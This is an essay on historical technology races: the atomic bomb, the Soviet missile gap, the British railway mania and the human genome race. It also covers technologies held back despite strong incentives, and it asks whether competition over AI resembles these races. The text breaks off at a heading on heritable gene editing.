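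In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that another refugee physicist, Leo Szilard, had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt first responded by setting up a committee with a tiny budget, although popular accounts often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. According to official cost figures that a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), total spending up to August 1942 was about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of what the project had cost by the end of 1945.

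Fear of Germany was already strong in 1939, so it cannot by itself explain why heavy spending on the atomic bomb began three years later. Two other things changed in 1941. A committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need only about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium, which made the fear worth acting on, and in December the United States entered the war.

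The Manhattan Project then grew from little more than talk in late 1942 to 125,310 employees 22 months later, according to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. Because many workers soon left and others replaced them, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one in every 250 Americans. His companion article, *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), puts the cost at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Developing and producing the B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

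Germany began with some of the best nuclear scientists in the world, and its army took charge of uranium research in 1939. Early in 1942 the army concluded that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control. The work continued under civilian direction at a much lower priority. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

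Why they stopped there is still in dispute. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) argues that this was a genuine weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. Walker thinks officials made a considered decision in 1942 that an industrial effort did not fit the needs of the war. A critic in Physics Today objected that Walker's main evidence was a single anonymous army report, and gave more weight to scientific mistakes and to theoreticians who had little talent or enthusiasm for industrial work. Others suspect that the scientists held back because they did not want Hitler to have the bomb.

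None of these explanations depends on Germany's leaders wanting power less than America's did. Wellerstein thinks the decisive difference was industrial. The United States spent about 80 per cent of its bomb project's money on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Germany never began to build such plants, so it would have had no bomb even if its physicists had fully understood how to build one.

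The German army's judgement was also rather good. Even with American resources, the Manhattan Project did not test a bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A smaller economy under bombardment would hardly have finished sooner. The Americans made the opposite decision under the same technical uncertainty, partly because they had enough resources to risk failure and partly because they thought Germany might succeed.

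For most of the war, the Allies were wrong about Germany's atomic programme. Preston (2017) describes how Allied intelligence officers had only small fragments of information, and how uncertainty combined with fear of the worst led them to assume that the German government was trying to build a bomb. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had sent to investigate German research, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the work was still at an early stage. Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that the Germans had a modest research programme and were in no great hurry to turn it into a weapon.

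This discovery did not stop the American project, although many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. One of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, told the nuclear researcher Arjun Makhijani that he and his colleagues had never worried about a Japanese bomb or imagined using their own against Japan. Rotblat left at the end of 1944, but hardly anyone followed him. According to official figures, the project spent another $411 million in the first seven months of 1945. Monthly spending was lower than at its 1944 peak, mainly because the plants were largely complete.

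By then the people in charge had other reasons to go on. The war with Japan continued, Groves would have to account for spending nearly $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Historians weigh these reasons differently. But Groves showed no less urgency after the original rival was gone. After the first test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium from one bomb into several bombs of a more efficient type. Wellerstein says Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb ready as soon as possible.

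### The missile gap

Twelve years later the United States misjudged another rival, and this time detailed records show how it happened. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to America. A few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing these missiles. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) found that the agency's analysts accepted this boast as fact in a June 1959 paper.

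American intelligence agencies published their most important forecast in February 1960. The table compares it with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had, according to later analysis.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Agencies' joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

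For mid-1961 the joint estimate was at least 35 times too high. The analysts could see that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, and their central mistake, though understandable, was to assume that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers. But the missile was huge, needed extensive facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

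Some evidence at the time suggested that the Soviet missile programme was small. A panel of outside experts that met in August 1959 had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests since the previous November, but learned of only 15. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a large deployment might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but could not find these workers. The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were failing to detect a large programme.

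The Air Force based its forecast largely on Soviet motives. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, held that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority and would not settle for a force that merely deterred attack. He therefore expected it to build as many missiles as superiority required. In 1960 the Army and Navy based their figures on what a single factory could produce, and by June 1961 their forecasts were close to the truth. At that point they expected the Soviet Union to have 100 to 200 launchers in mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 550.

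Each service also stood to gain from its own estimate of Soviet missiles. A higher number would justify more American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force, and the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that the footnotes advanced the services' short-term interests. So the Army and Navy may have been right partly because the accurate answer happened to suit their interests.

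Better evidence ended the dispute. In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told them that Khrushchev's great missile force hardly existed. Satellite photographs from that June and July identified two launch complexes. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still insisted on about 50 launchers in mid-1961. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

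The agencies still believed, with good reason, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They also estimated that the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Soviet leaders did want power, but their clumsy first ICBM limited how far they could pursue it, and meanwhile they put their effort into weapons that already worked well enough.

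A CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it. It attributed the alarm to the impression that Soviet rockets and satellites had made on everyone, including the estimators. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but the point is reasonable, because Sputnik could frighten people who had never seen a secret estimate. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), public belief in the gap helped make missiles an issue in the very close presidential election of 1960 and set patterns that lasted through the Cold War. By 1967 the United States had deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, although its leaders had known since 1961 that the gap did not exist.

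### How much sooner the weapons came

How much time a race saved depends on when the weapon would have arrived without one. Nobody can observe that date, but there is some evidence about it for each of these weapons.

The Anglo-German race probably did little to bring about the dreadnought or hasten its arrival, because Britain designed the ship while its planners were still more concerned about France and Russia. The race did increase the number of ships and, to some extent, their size. Britain ordered two in one year and eight in the next, and six of those eight had 13.5-inch guns, compared with the *Dreadnought*'s 12-inch guns. The missile gap had a similar effect. False estimates of Soviet missile numbers strengthened the case for building more American missiles, but they came too late to affect when the first one would work. The United States had been working seriously on Atlas, its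 first ICBM, since the mid-1950s and had it in service in 1959, before the argument over Soviet numbers reached its height.

The atomic bomb is the weapon most likely to have arrived years earlier because of a race. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. Postwar events support him. Spending on the American programme fell from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946, once there was no enemy to beat, though by then the expensive plants already existed. Britain took nearly six years to go from deciding to build its own bomb, in January 1947, to testing one, in October 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and everybody knew that a bomb was possible. A peacetime American project starting from the physics of 1939 might easily have taken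 until the 1950s, but this is a guess, and a war without a German uranium project might still have produced a crash programme for some other reason.

By 1942 physicists knew in outline how to make an atomic bomb. Unlike with battleships and missiles, the main obstacle was the vast industrial effort needed to produce the material. Money and labour can shorten this work, especially when the buyer pays for several methods at once, as Groves did. If the obstacle had been a missing discovery, fear of Germany would have sped up the bomb much less. Fear could not have produced a bomb in 1935, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

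A race can also make people accept dangers to beat a rival who is hardly competing. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. Its example is the first test, which went ahead despite a small remaining worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

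### Is AI another arms race?

People who compare AI with these races usually have the atomic bomb in mind. The two cases look similar because two great powers fear each other, the technology might give one of them a lasting advantage, and neither knows quite how far the other has got. But according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with many uses that are not weapons. Most accept that there could be an arms race in military uses of AI, and some prefer "technology race" for the wider competition.

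The objection has some force, because one side's gain in a general-purpose technology is not always the other's loss. A new German battleship made Britain less safe and brought it no benefit. A Chinese AI system that finds better drugs or translates documents does not harm Americans, who may even use it themselves. Much of the competition in AI is therefore over benefits that both sides can enjoy. The objection is weaker for AGI, because a system that could do nearly all mental work could also design weapons, plan military campaigns and break into computers. If such a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, its peaceful uses would do little to reassure a rival.

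Private ownership also distinguishes AI from the atomic bomb. In 1944 the bomb had one buyer and no public market, and nobody could make money by releasing it early. AI companies sell to the public, so they have an incentive to work on whatever customers will pay for, and to publish enough about their products to attract buyers. Their investors may want wealth without caring which country is ahead. A forecaster who saw AI only as an arms race would miss most of these incentives. But private business also played a part in the older races. Bönker describes how naval industries and their friends in politics and the press helped to keep the battleship race going. A company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation has a similar incentive to warn about a foreign rival.

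Some critics suspect that this is already happening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, and notes that AI lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Some of them may believe it, and others may be exaggerating. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI.

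These warnings fit the cases of the German bomb and the Soviet missiles, but those cases do not prove them right. Both are famous overestimates, which people remember because they were embarrassing, and governments can also underestimate a rival. China's public behaviour is limited evidence too, since a state that was secretly racing would have reason to look relaxed. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and they add that it may feel compelled to join one if Americans keep insisting that it already has. That would be another security dilemma, in which a mistaken belief led China to join the race.

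Mistakes about AI may also be harder to correct than the mistaken belief in a missile gap was. Satellites could settle that question because missile launchers are large and stay in one place, so analysts could count them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count in this way, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. An intelligence agency can photograph a data centre, or estimate its power use from the electricity grid, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes, but this would reveal the size of the effort and not how capable the resulting system was. However, anyone can test the AI systems that companies sell, whereas nobody could buy a Soviet missile and try it out. A government therefore has good evidence about a rival's public products and much poorer evidence about whatever its laboratories have not released.

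## Races for profit: railways and the human genome

Governments paid for battleships and bombs out of taxes and kept what they built. A company that races for profit has to persuade investors to pay in advance for a return they may never get. Even if the technology works, the investors may gain little, because competitors copy it, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit.

The economist Tim Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, illustrates this with what he calls the alchemist's fallacy. If somebody learned to turn lead into gold, others would soon learn it too, and gold would become cheap. He cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that American companies kept 3.7 per cent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to everybody else, mostly consumers. The figure is an average, so it does not predict the split for any one invention, but it shows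 how a technology could enrich the public while ruining the people who paid for it.

It also suggests why some people think investment manias are useful. Investors who expected to keep so little might sensibly refuse to pay, so some projects might be funded only when investors are too optimistic.

### The railway mania of the 1840s

The first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of line, and many well-informed people thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends led investors to look for more lines to build.

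Promoters formed a company, chose a route and sold shares. Buyers paid only a deposit at first, about 10 per cent according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. The company demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, when it needed money for construction. The promoters also needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell.

If an investor paid a £5 deposit on a £50 share and enthusiasm then raised its price by £5, the investor could sell and double their money before any track was laid. An investor who kept the share still owed £45. The arrangement therefore attracted both people who wanted to own a railway and people who only wanted to resell the shares.

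In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko gives figures showing how construction followed the excitement. The table compares railway investment with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year.

| Year | Miles authorised by Parliament | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
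| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 |

At the peak, investors put more than twice as much into railways as the government spent on its armed forces. Almost all of this money came from private individuals, and the labourers building the lines outnumbered the British Army by about two to one, as Odlyzko notes elsewhere.

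Parliament authorised 9,768 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. By 1852 the companies had built a little over half of that, some 5,300 miles. (Odlyzko's figure of about 60 per cent appears to include the 2,000 miles already open.) Even so, the network more than tripled, from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 7,336 in 1852.

Much of the railway building continued after shareholders had lost hope of getting rich. Investment was as high in 1850 as in 1845, although by then they felt crushed. They kept paying because their earlier optimism had led them to spend so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none.

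Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that first sold for £50, once reached £120, and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. A widely used index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between July 1845 and October 1849. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, tracked the established railways, which had customers before the mania began, separately from other large companies. From a base of 1,000 in January 1843, his railway index rose to 1,718 in August 1845 and ended 1850 at 727, while the index for the other companies ended at 1,042. Dividends on these railways rose from 4.3 per cent of the shares' face value to 7.2 per cent in 1847, then fell to 2.9 per cent.

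Odlyzko attributes most of the losses to errors in the forecasts. Construction cost about 50 per cent more than projected, running costs took half of revenue instead of 40 per cent, and revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower than forecast. Even the official forecasts were for a return of only about 7 per cent. For example, a line forecast to cost £100 and earn £11.67 a year would have made a profit of £7. With these errors, it would have cost £150 and earned 35 per cent less, or £7.58. Half of that would have gone on running costs, leaving a profit of £3.79, a return of about 2.5 per cent.

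Fraud worsened the collapse but cannot explain why it hit almost every line. George Hudson, the "railway king", paid dividends to existing shareholders out of money he had just raised from new ones. But Campbell reports that shareholders' inquiries in 1849 found serious misconduct mainly in Hudson's companies and few major problems elsewhere.

Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 they had enough information to see that the railways as a whole could not earn what they hoped. Campbell compared the prices of railway shares and other shares in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares appeared relatively overpriced in 68 of those weeks, but in only four once he allowed for the dividend growth that followed. He concludes that investors predicted dividends fairly well for the next few years but badly for the longer term. The two findings are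 compatible, since Campbell tests whether investors treated railways like other shares and Odlyzko tests whether their expectations were realistic. Campbell's sample also leaves out the new projects, for which investors had the most extravagant hopes.

Passengers did much better than shareholders. Fares fell, and third-class traffic on the ten largest railways nearly tripled between 1843 and 1846. The construction spending may also have spared Britain a depression in 1846–47. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that financing railways through a bubble, rather than planning them centrally as much of Europe did, left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems. During an earlier boom in the 1830s, the *Edinburgh Review* had complained that two, three or four companies were starting rival lines between the same places. A second line gives passengers some choice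 and perhaps lower fares, but it takes much of its traffic from the first, so the public gets far less for the money than it did from the first line. The mania probably left the public better off than if nobody had built the extra lines, but it is much harder to say whether it did better than a planned network would have done.

### The race to sequence the human genome

The human genome is a person's complete set of DNA, about three billion chemical letters long, and sequencing it means working out the order of those letters. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years. Its parent, PE Corporation, made the new sequencing machines that Celera would use.

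The public project first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it had mapped, then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. Celera proposed to break up the whole genome at once and have computers fit the fragments together. This method, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was faster, but the genome contains many repeated stretches, and critics doubted that a computer could tell where each belonged.

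Venter (2000) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* that Celera was an information company, comparable to the financial data firm Bloomberg. It would publish the basic sequence free when complete and charge subscribers for early access, analysis and software. Five large drug companies had already signed up. Celera also hoped to develop and license between 100 and 300 medically important genes, and had filed 6,500 provisional patent applications to preserve its priority while it chose them.

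Venter explained the hurry by saying that over five million Americans had died of cancer since Congress began funding genome research. He may well have meant it, but he was speaking to legislators on behalf of a company with shareholders. Long life and wealth were both reasons to sequence the genome faster, so we cannot tell from his choice to do so which mattered more to him.

The public project had reason to worry about its survival. Seachrist reported in BioWorld in June 1998 that it had cost $1.9 billion so far and that Congress was asking whether to keep funding it. According to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, scientists associated with the project at first insisted that there was no race and that Celera would at best produce a "rough draft" full of holes. Within months, the public project's leaders had announced a draft of their own.

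*New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) moved the deadline for the finished sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003 and added a "working draft" due by the end of 2001. The project would still work from mapped pieces of the genome, but would now produce a rough version of most of it before filling the gaps. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* reported that the draft was later moved up to spring 2000. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes both the change of priority and a request for more money as responses to Celera.

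Celera was not the only reason for the new dates. NHGRI (1998), the government institute that led the American effort, said in a press release that the plan came out of a year and a half of consultation, which must have begun before Celera existed. Collins and colleagues said that better technology and experience of large-scale sequencing had made them confident of finishing early. Those improvements were available to both sides and might have brought the dates forward without Celera. Competition probably explains the rush to produce a draft better than it explains the earlier date for the finished sequence, since the leaders of the public project had dismissed a draft until a rival promised one.

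Celera also relied on its competitor's data. Since 1996 the public project had required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In January 2000 Celera announced that it had 90 per cent of the genome in its database, but its own data covered only 81 per cent and the rest came from the public project. Venter warned Congress that the public scientists might sacrifice quality to claim victory. He had an interest in saying so, but their data still consisted of hundreds of thousands of unordered fragments.

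On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, appeared together at a briefing on the first survey of the entire human genome, though neither side had finished (White House, 2000). *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the public project's data sharing, describes the result as a brokered tie, so the date is weak evidence of which method was faster. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

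Celera had always stood to gain little compared with the value of the genome, because a competitor was about to give the same information away. It could sell only early access, and drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for data that they knew would be free by 2003. That advantage was temporary, and by July 2001 Venter was telling Congress that Celera was becoming a company that developed treatments (*Statement of J. Craig Venter, PhD, President, Celera Genomics*, 2001).

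### What Celera's temporary rights did to later research

Between 2001 and 2003 some genes were in Celera's database but not yet in the public one. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product had to negotiate a licence. Celera enforced these terms by contract rather than by patent, and they no longer restricted the use of a gene once the public project had also sequenced it.

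The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used Celera's temporary terms to test whether ownership of a discovery holds back research that builds on it. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under those terms for a time. She compared them with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, against 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

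This comparison could mislead, because the public project had deliberately prioritized some genes already known to matter in medicine, and the genes left to Celera might have been less interesting. Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, which made the gap smaller but did not remove it. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased after Celera's terms lapsed.

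Williams's cleanest test used only Celera genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict its year. As late as 2008, a smaller share of the genes that stayed under Celera's terms for the extra year had a known link to a trait. The data are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of ownership and never making it up. Across her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's ownership reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

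She suggests several reasons. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and might copy the idea. Companies often negotiated only after spending money on research, when their bargaining position was weak. Even academics, who were supposed to be free to use the data, were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

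Williams notes that this does not make Celera's entry harmful overall. Some researchers may have moved to other genes instead of doing less research, and if Celera hastened the sequencing of the whole genome, everybody gained time. If Celera's genes were otherwise average, a loss of 25 per cent on 6 per cent of genes is about 1.5 per cent of all such research. A speed-up of even a few months across the whole genome could plausibly be worth more than that. The public could have had both any speed-up and open access to the data if somebody had paid Celera a lump sum to release it, which is close to an alternative that Williams discusses.

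### Direction, speed and waste

The hope of wealth did not determine the technology in either race. Railway investors put their money into something they could already ride on, and Celera took up a goal that public funders had set eight years earlier. Promoters in the 1830s also offered trains driven by sails and by rockets, and the public's desire for profit did not make those work. The profit motive had more influence on details, such as which towns got a second line and who could use a gene without a licence.

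Public money could also pay for railways and genome sequencing. Odlyzko notes that governments everywhere else, including in the United States, helped to finance railways. The public genome project would very probably have finished without Celera if Congress had kept funding it.

Money could speed up railway construction because engineers already knew how to build railways, and the remaining work was mostly digging. In this respect, railways resembled the plants that made material for the atomic bomb. The genome race had to wait for better tools. In 1998 the public laboratories could sequence about 90 million letters a year, so the human genome's three billion would have taken them more than thirty years. Celera's plan depended on newly available machines, powerful computers, and a shotgun method that Venter's group had first used on bacteria.

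Both races duplicated work. The public scientists resequenced every gene that Celera had reached first, and railway companies built second lines between the same towns. A second line does not improve the first, but two independent sequences can fill each other's gaps. Venter said that combining the two methods on the fruit fly had given a better genome than either alone.

The railway and genome races are famous for what they produced, so they cannot show how often a race for profit succeeds or how much sooner it produces results. Even the railway booms had different outcomes, although the country, the technology and the desire for wealth were the same each time. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different* that the mania of the 1830s was eventually profitable for its investors, while those of the 1840s and 1860s were not.

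The European contest over third-generation (3G) mobile phones went worse. Around 2000, telephone companies bid on the order of €100 billion for licences to use the radio frequencies, expecting to sell video calls and mobile internet access. Odlyzko counts this among the two largest investment disasters of the internet bubble. Suitable phones were not ready, networks opened late, and some winning bidders gave up without building one. The licence fees went to governments and did nothing to produce a better phone. Mobile internet became enormously popular only years later.

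Harford compares railways with AI, where spending is now also enormous. If AI's benefits spread as widely as those in Nordhaus's estimate, it could be good for society and catastrophic for investors. Odlyzko told Harford he was unimpressed by the analogy, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. AI companies are in a stronger position than the 3G bidders were, since they already have products that many people pay for. But much of their investment is a bet on systems that do not exist yet, so investors cannot inspect a working example, as railway investors could with the Liverpool and Manchester line.

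## Technologies held back despite strong incentives

People often argue that someone will build any technology that benefits its builder, and that anyone who holds back only lets a rival go first. The philosopher John Gray predicted something similar. The races to build battleships, bombs and railways seem to support his prediction, but people remember those races because they produced something. So a proper test needs technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to build but did not.

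AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases of technologies held back despite strong incentives in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a case as one in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. For example, a company would qualify if it dropped a profitable product because the product might hurt strangers, but not if it dropped a product to avoid losing money.

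AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then studied the promising ones. It was looking for restraint, so its collection can show that restraint happens but not how often. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that most people's memories are biased the other way, because weapons that states abandoned are much less well known than those they built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. But he says states often stopped because of cost or infighting, and AI Impacts would not count those cases.

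The project had not published a standard method for valuing what an actor gave up. Jeffrey Heninger, the main author of the three finished case studies, estimated a broad range for what the world or a country would have gained. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, $1–10 billion a year for nuclear power in some countries, and $1–10 trillion in total for faster trials of COVID-19 vaccines. Hardly any of this money would have gone to the people who made the decisions, so the totals overstate their incentive to proceed.

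### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is to put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. He also thinks the risks, such as shifts in rainfall, are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Many climate scientists would dispute that, and if they are right, the incentive to use geoengineering is weaker than he says.

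No single actor could collect the trillions of dollars in global benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on top of its existing climate policies, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to protect its market, but it would risk losing customers who disapproved.

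Opposition to geoengineering began among scientists. The subject was taboo before 2006, and researchers published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, broke the taboo with an article, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start. Heninger counts two attempts to test the stratospheric method between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so governments rarely funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment, joining with indigenous groups where possible. For example, a Harvard team's plan to fly a balloon over northern Sweden ended in 2021 after the Saami Council objected.

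The campaigners feared the precedent more than the experiments. The climate scientist Katharine Ricke, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), called this a well-founded anxiety about "what they will lead to next and next and next". Blocking experiments also prevents deployment, since large countries seem unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. Opponents can then cite the lack of evidence, which they helped to cause, as a reason for caution.

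The start-up Make Sunsets has already ignored the norm. In April 2022 it released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The balloons were far too small to affect the climate. Cooling the planet would take a fleet of aircraft flying for years, and other governments would almost certainly notice.

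### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a different case, because some countries resisted it and others did not. After the 1973 oil crisis, France announced a huge building programme without a parliamentary debate, and it now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to start again, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum.

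The United States made nuclear reactors very expensive without banning them. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023), local protests in the early 1960s stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California and grew into national organisations. Regulators then tightened the safety rules repeatedly, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended to raise costs or regulators had no reason to care about them.

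His estimate of the American loss is easy to follow. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose a fifth of that came from reactors instead of coal, and that under better rules nuclear electricity cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. Then

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Coal power causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, so switching from coal to nuclear would also save about 20,000 lives a year. But the $20 saving depends on American builders matching South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero. At actual prices, an American power company would therefore have had little incentive to switch, and it could not have charged anyone for the cleaner air.

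Germany lost less, but its loss was less hypothetical because its reactors already existed. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all, mainly because the public feared nuclear power. The last one shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing the first half added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

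### Human challenge trials

Researchers normally test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people and waiting to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to join such trials. The first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

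AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there over 25 months, so two months' share is $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. A second method in the paper, which compares deaths in the years before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 deaths.

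Even the two-month saving is doubtful. The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But Heninger reports that preparations usually take at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results anyway. The trial might therefore have saved no time unless researchers had taken greater risks with the volunteers.

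The study is more convincing about why the system moves slowly. In America an ethics board must approve research on people. The board gets the blame if a trial it approved goes wrong, but the scientists get the credit if the trial saves many lives. Nobody can appeal against the board's decisions. Congress created these boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one in which researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. The boards still approve challenge trials for malaria, cholera and other diseases, so they have slowed the method down but not ended it.

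*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay by the founder of AI Impacts, describes a longer delay. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing some 500,000 people a year worldwide. The wish for long life was a reason both to ban such trials and to allow them. Regulators were protecting a few identifiable volunteers, but possibly harming many more people whom nobody could name.

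### Heritable gene editing

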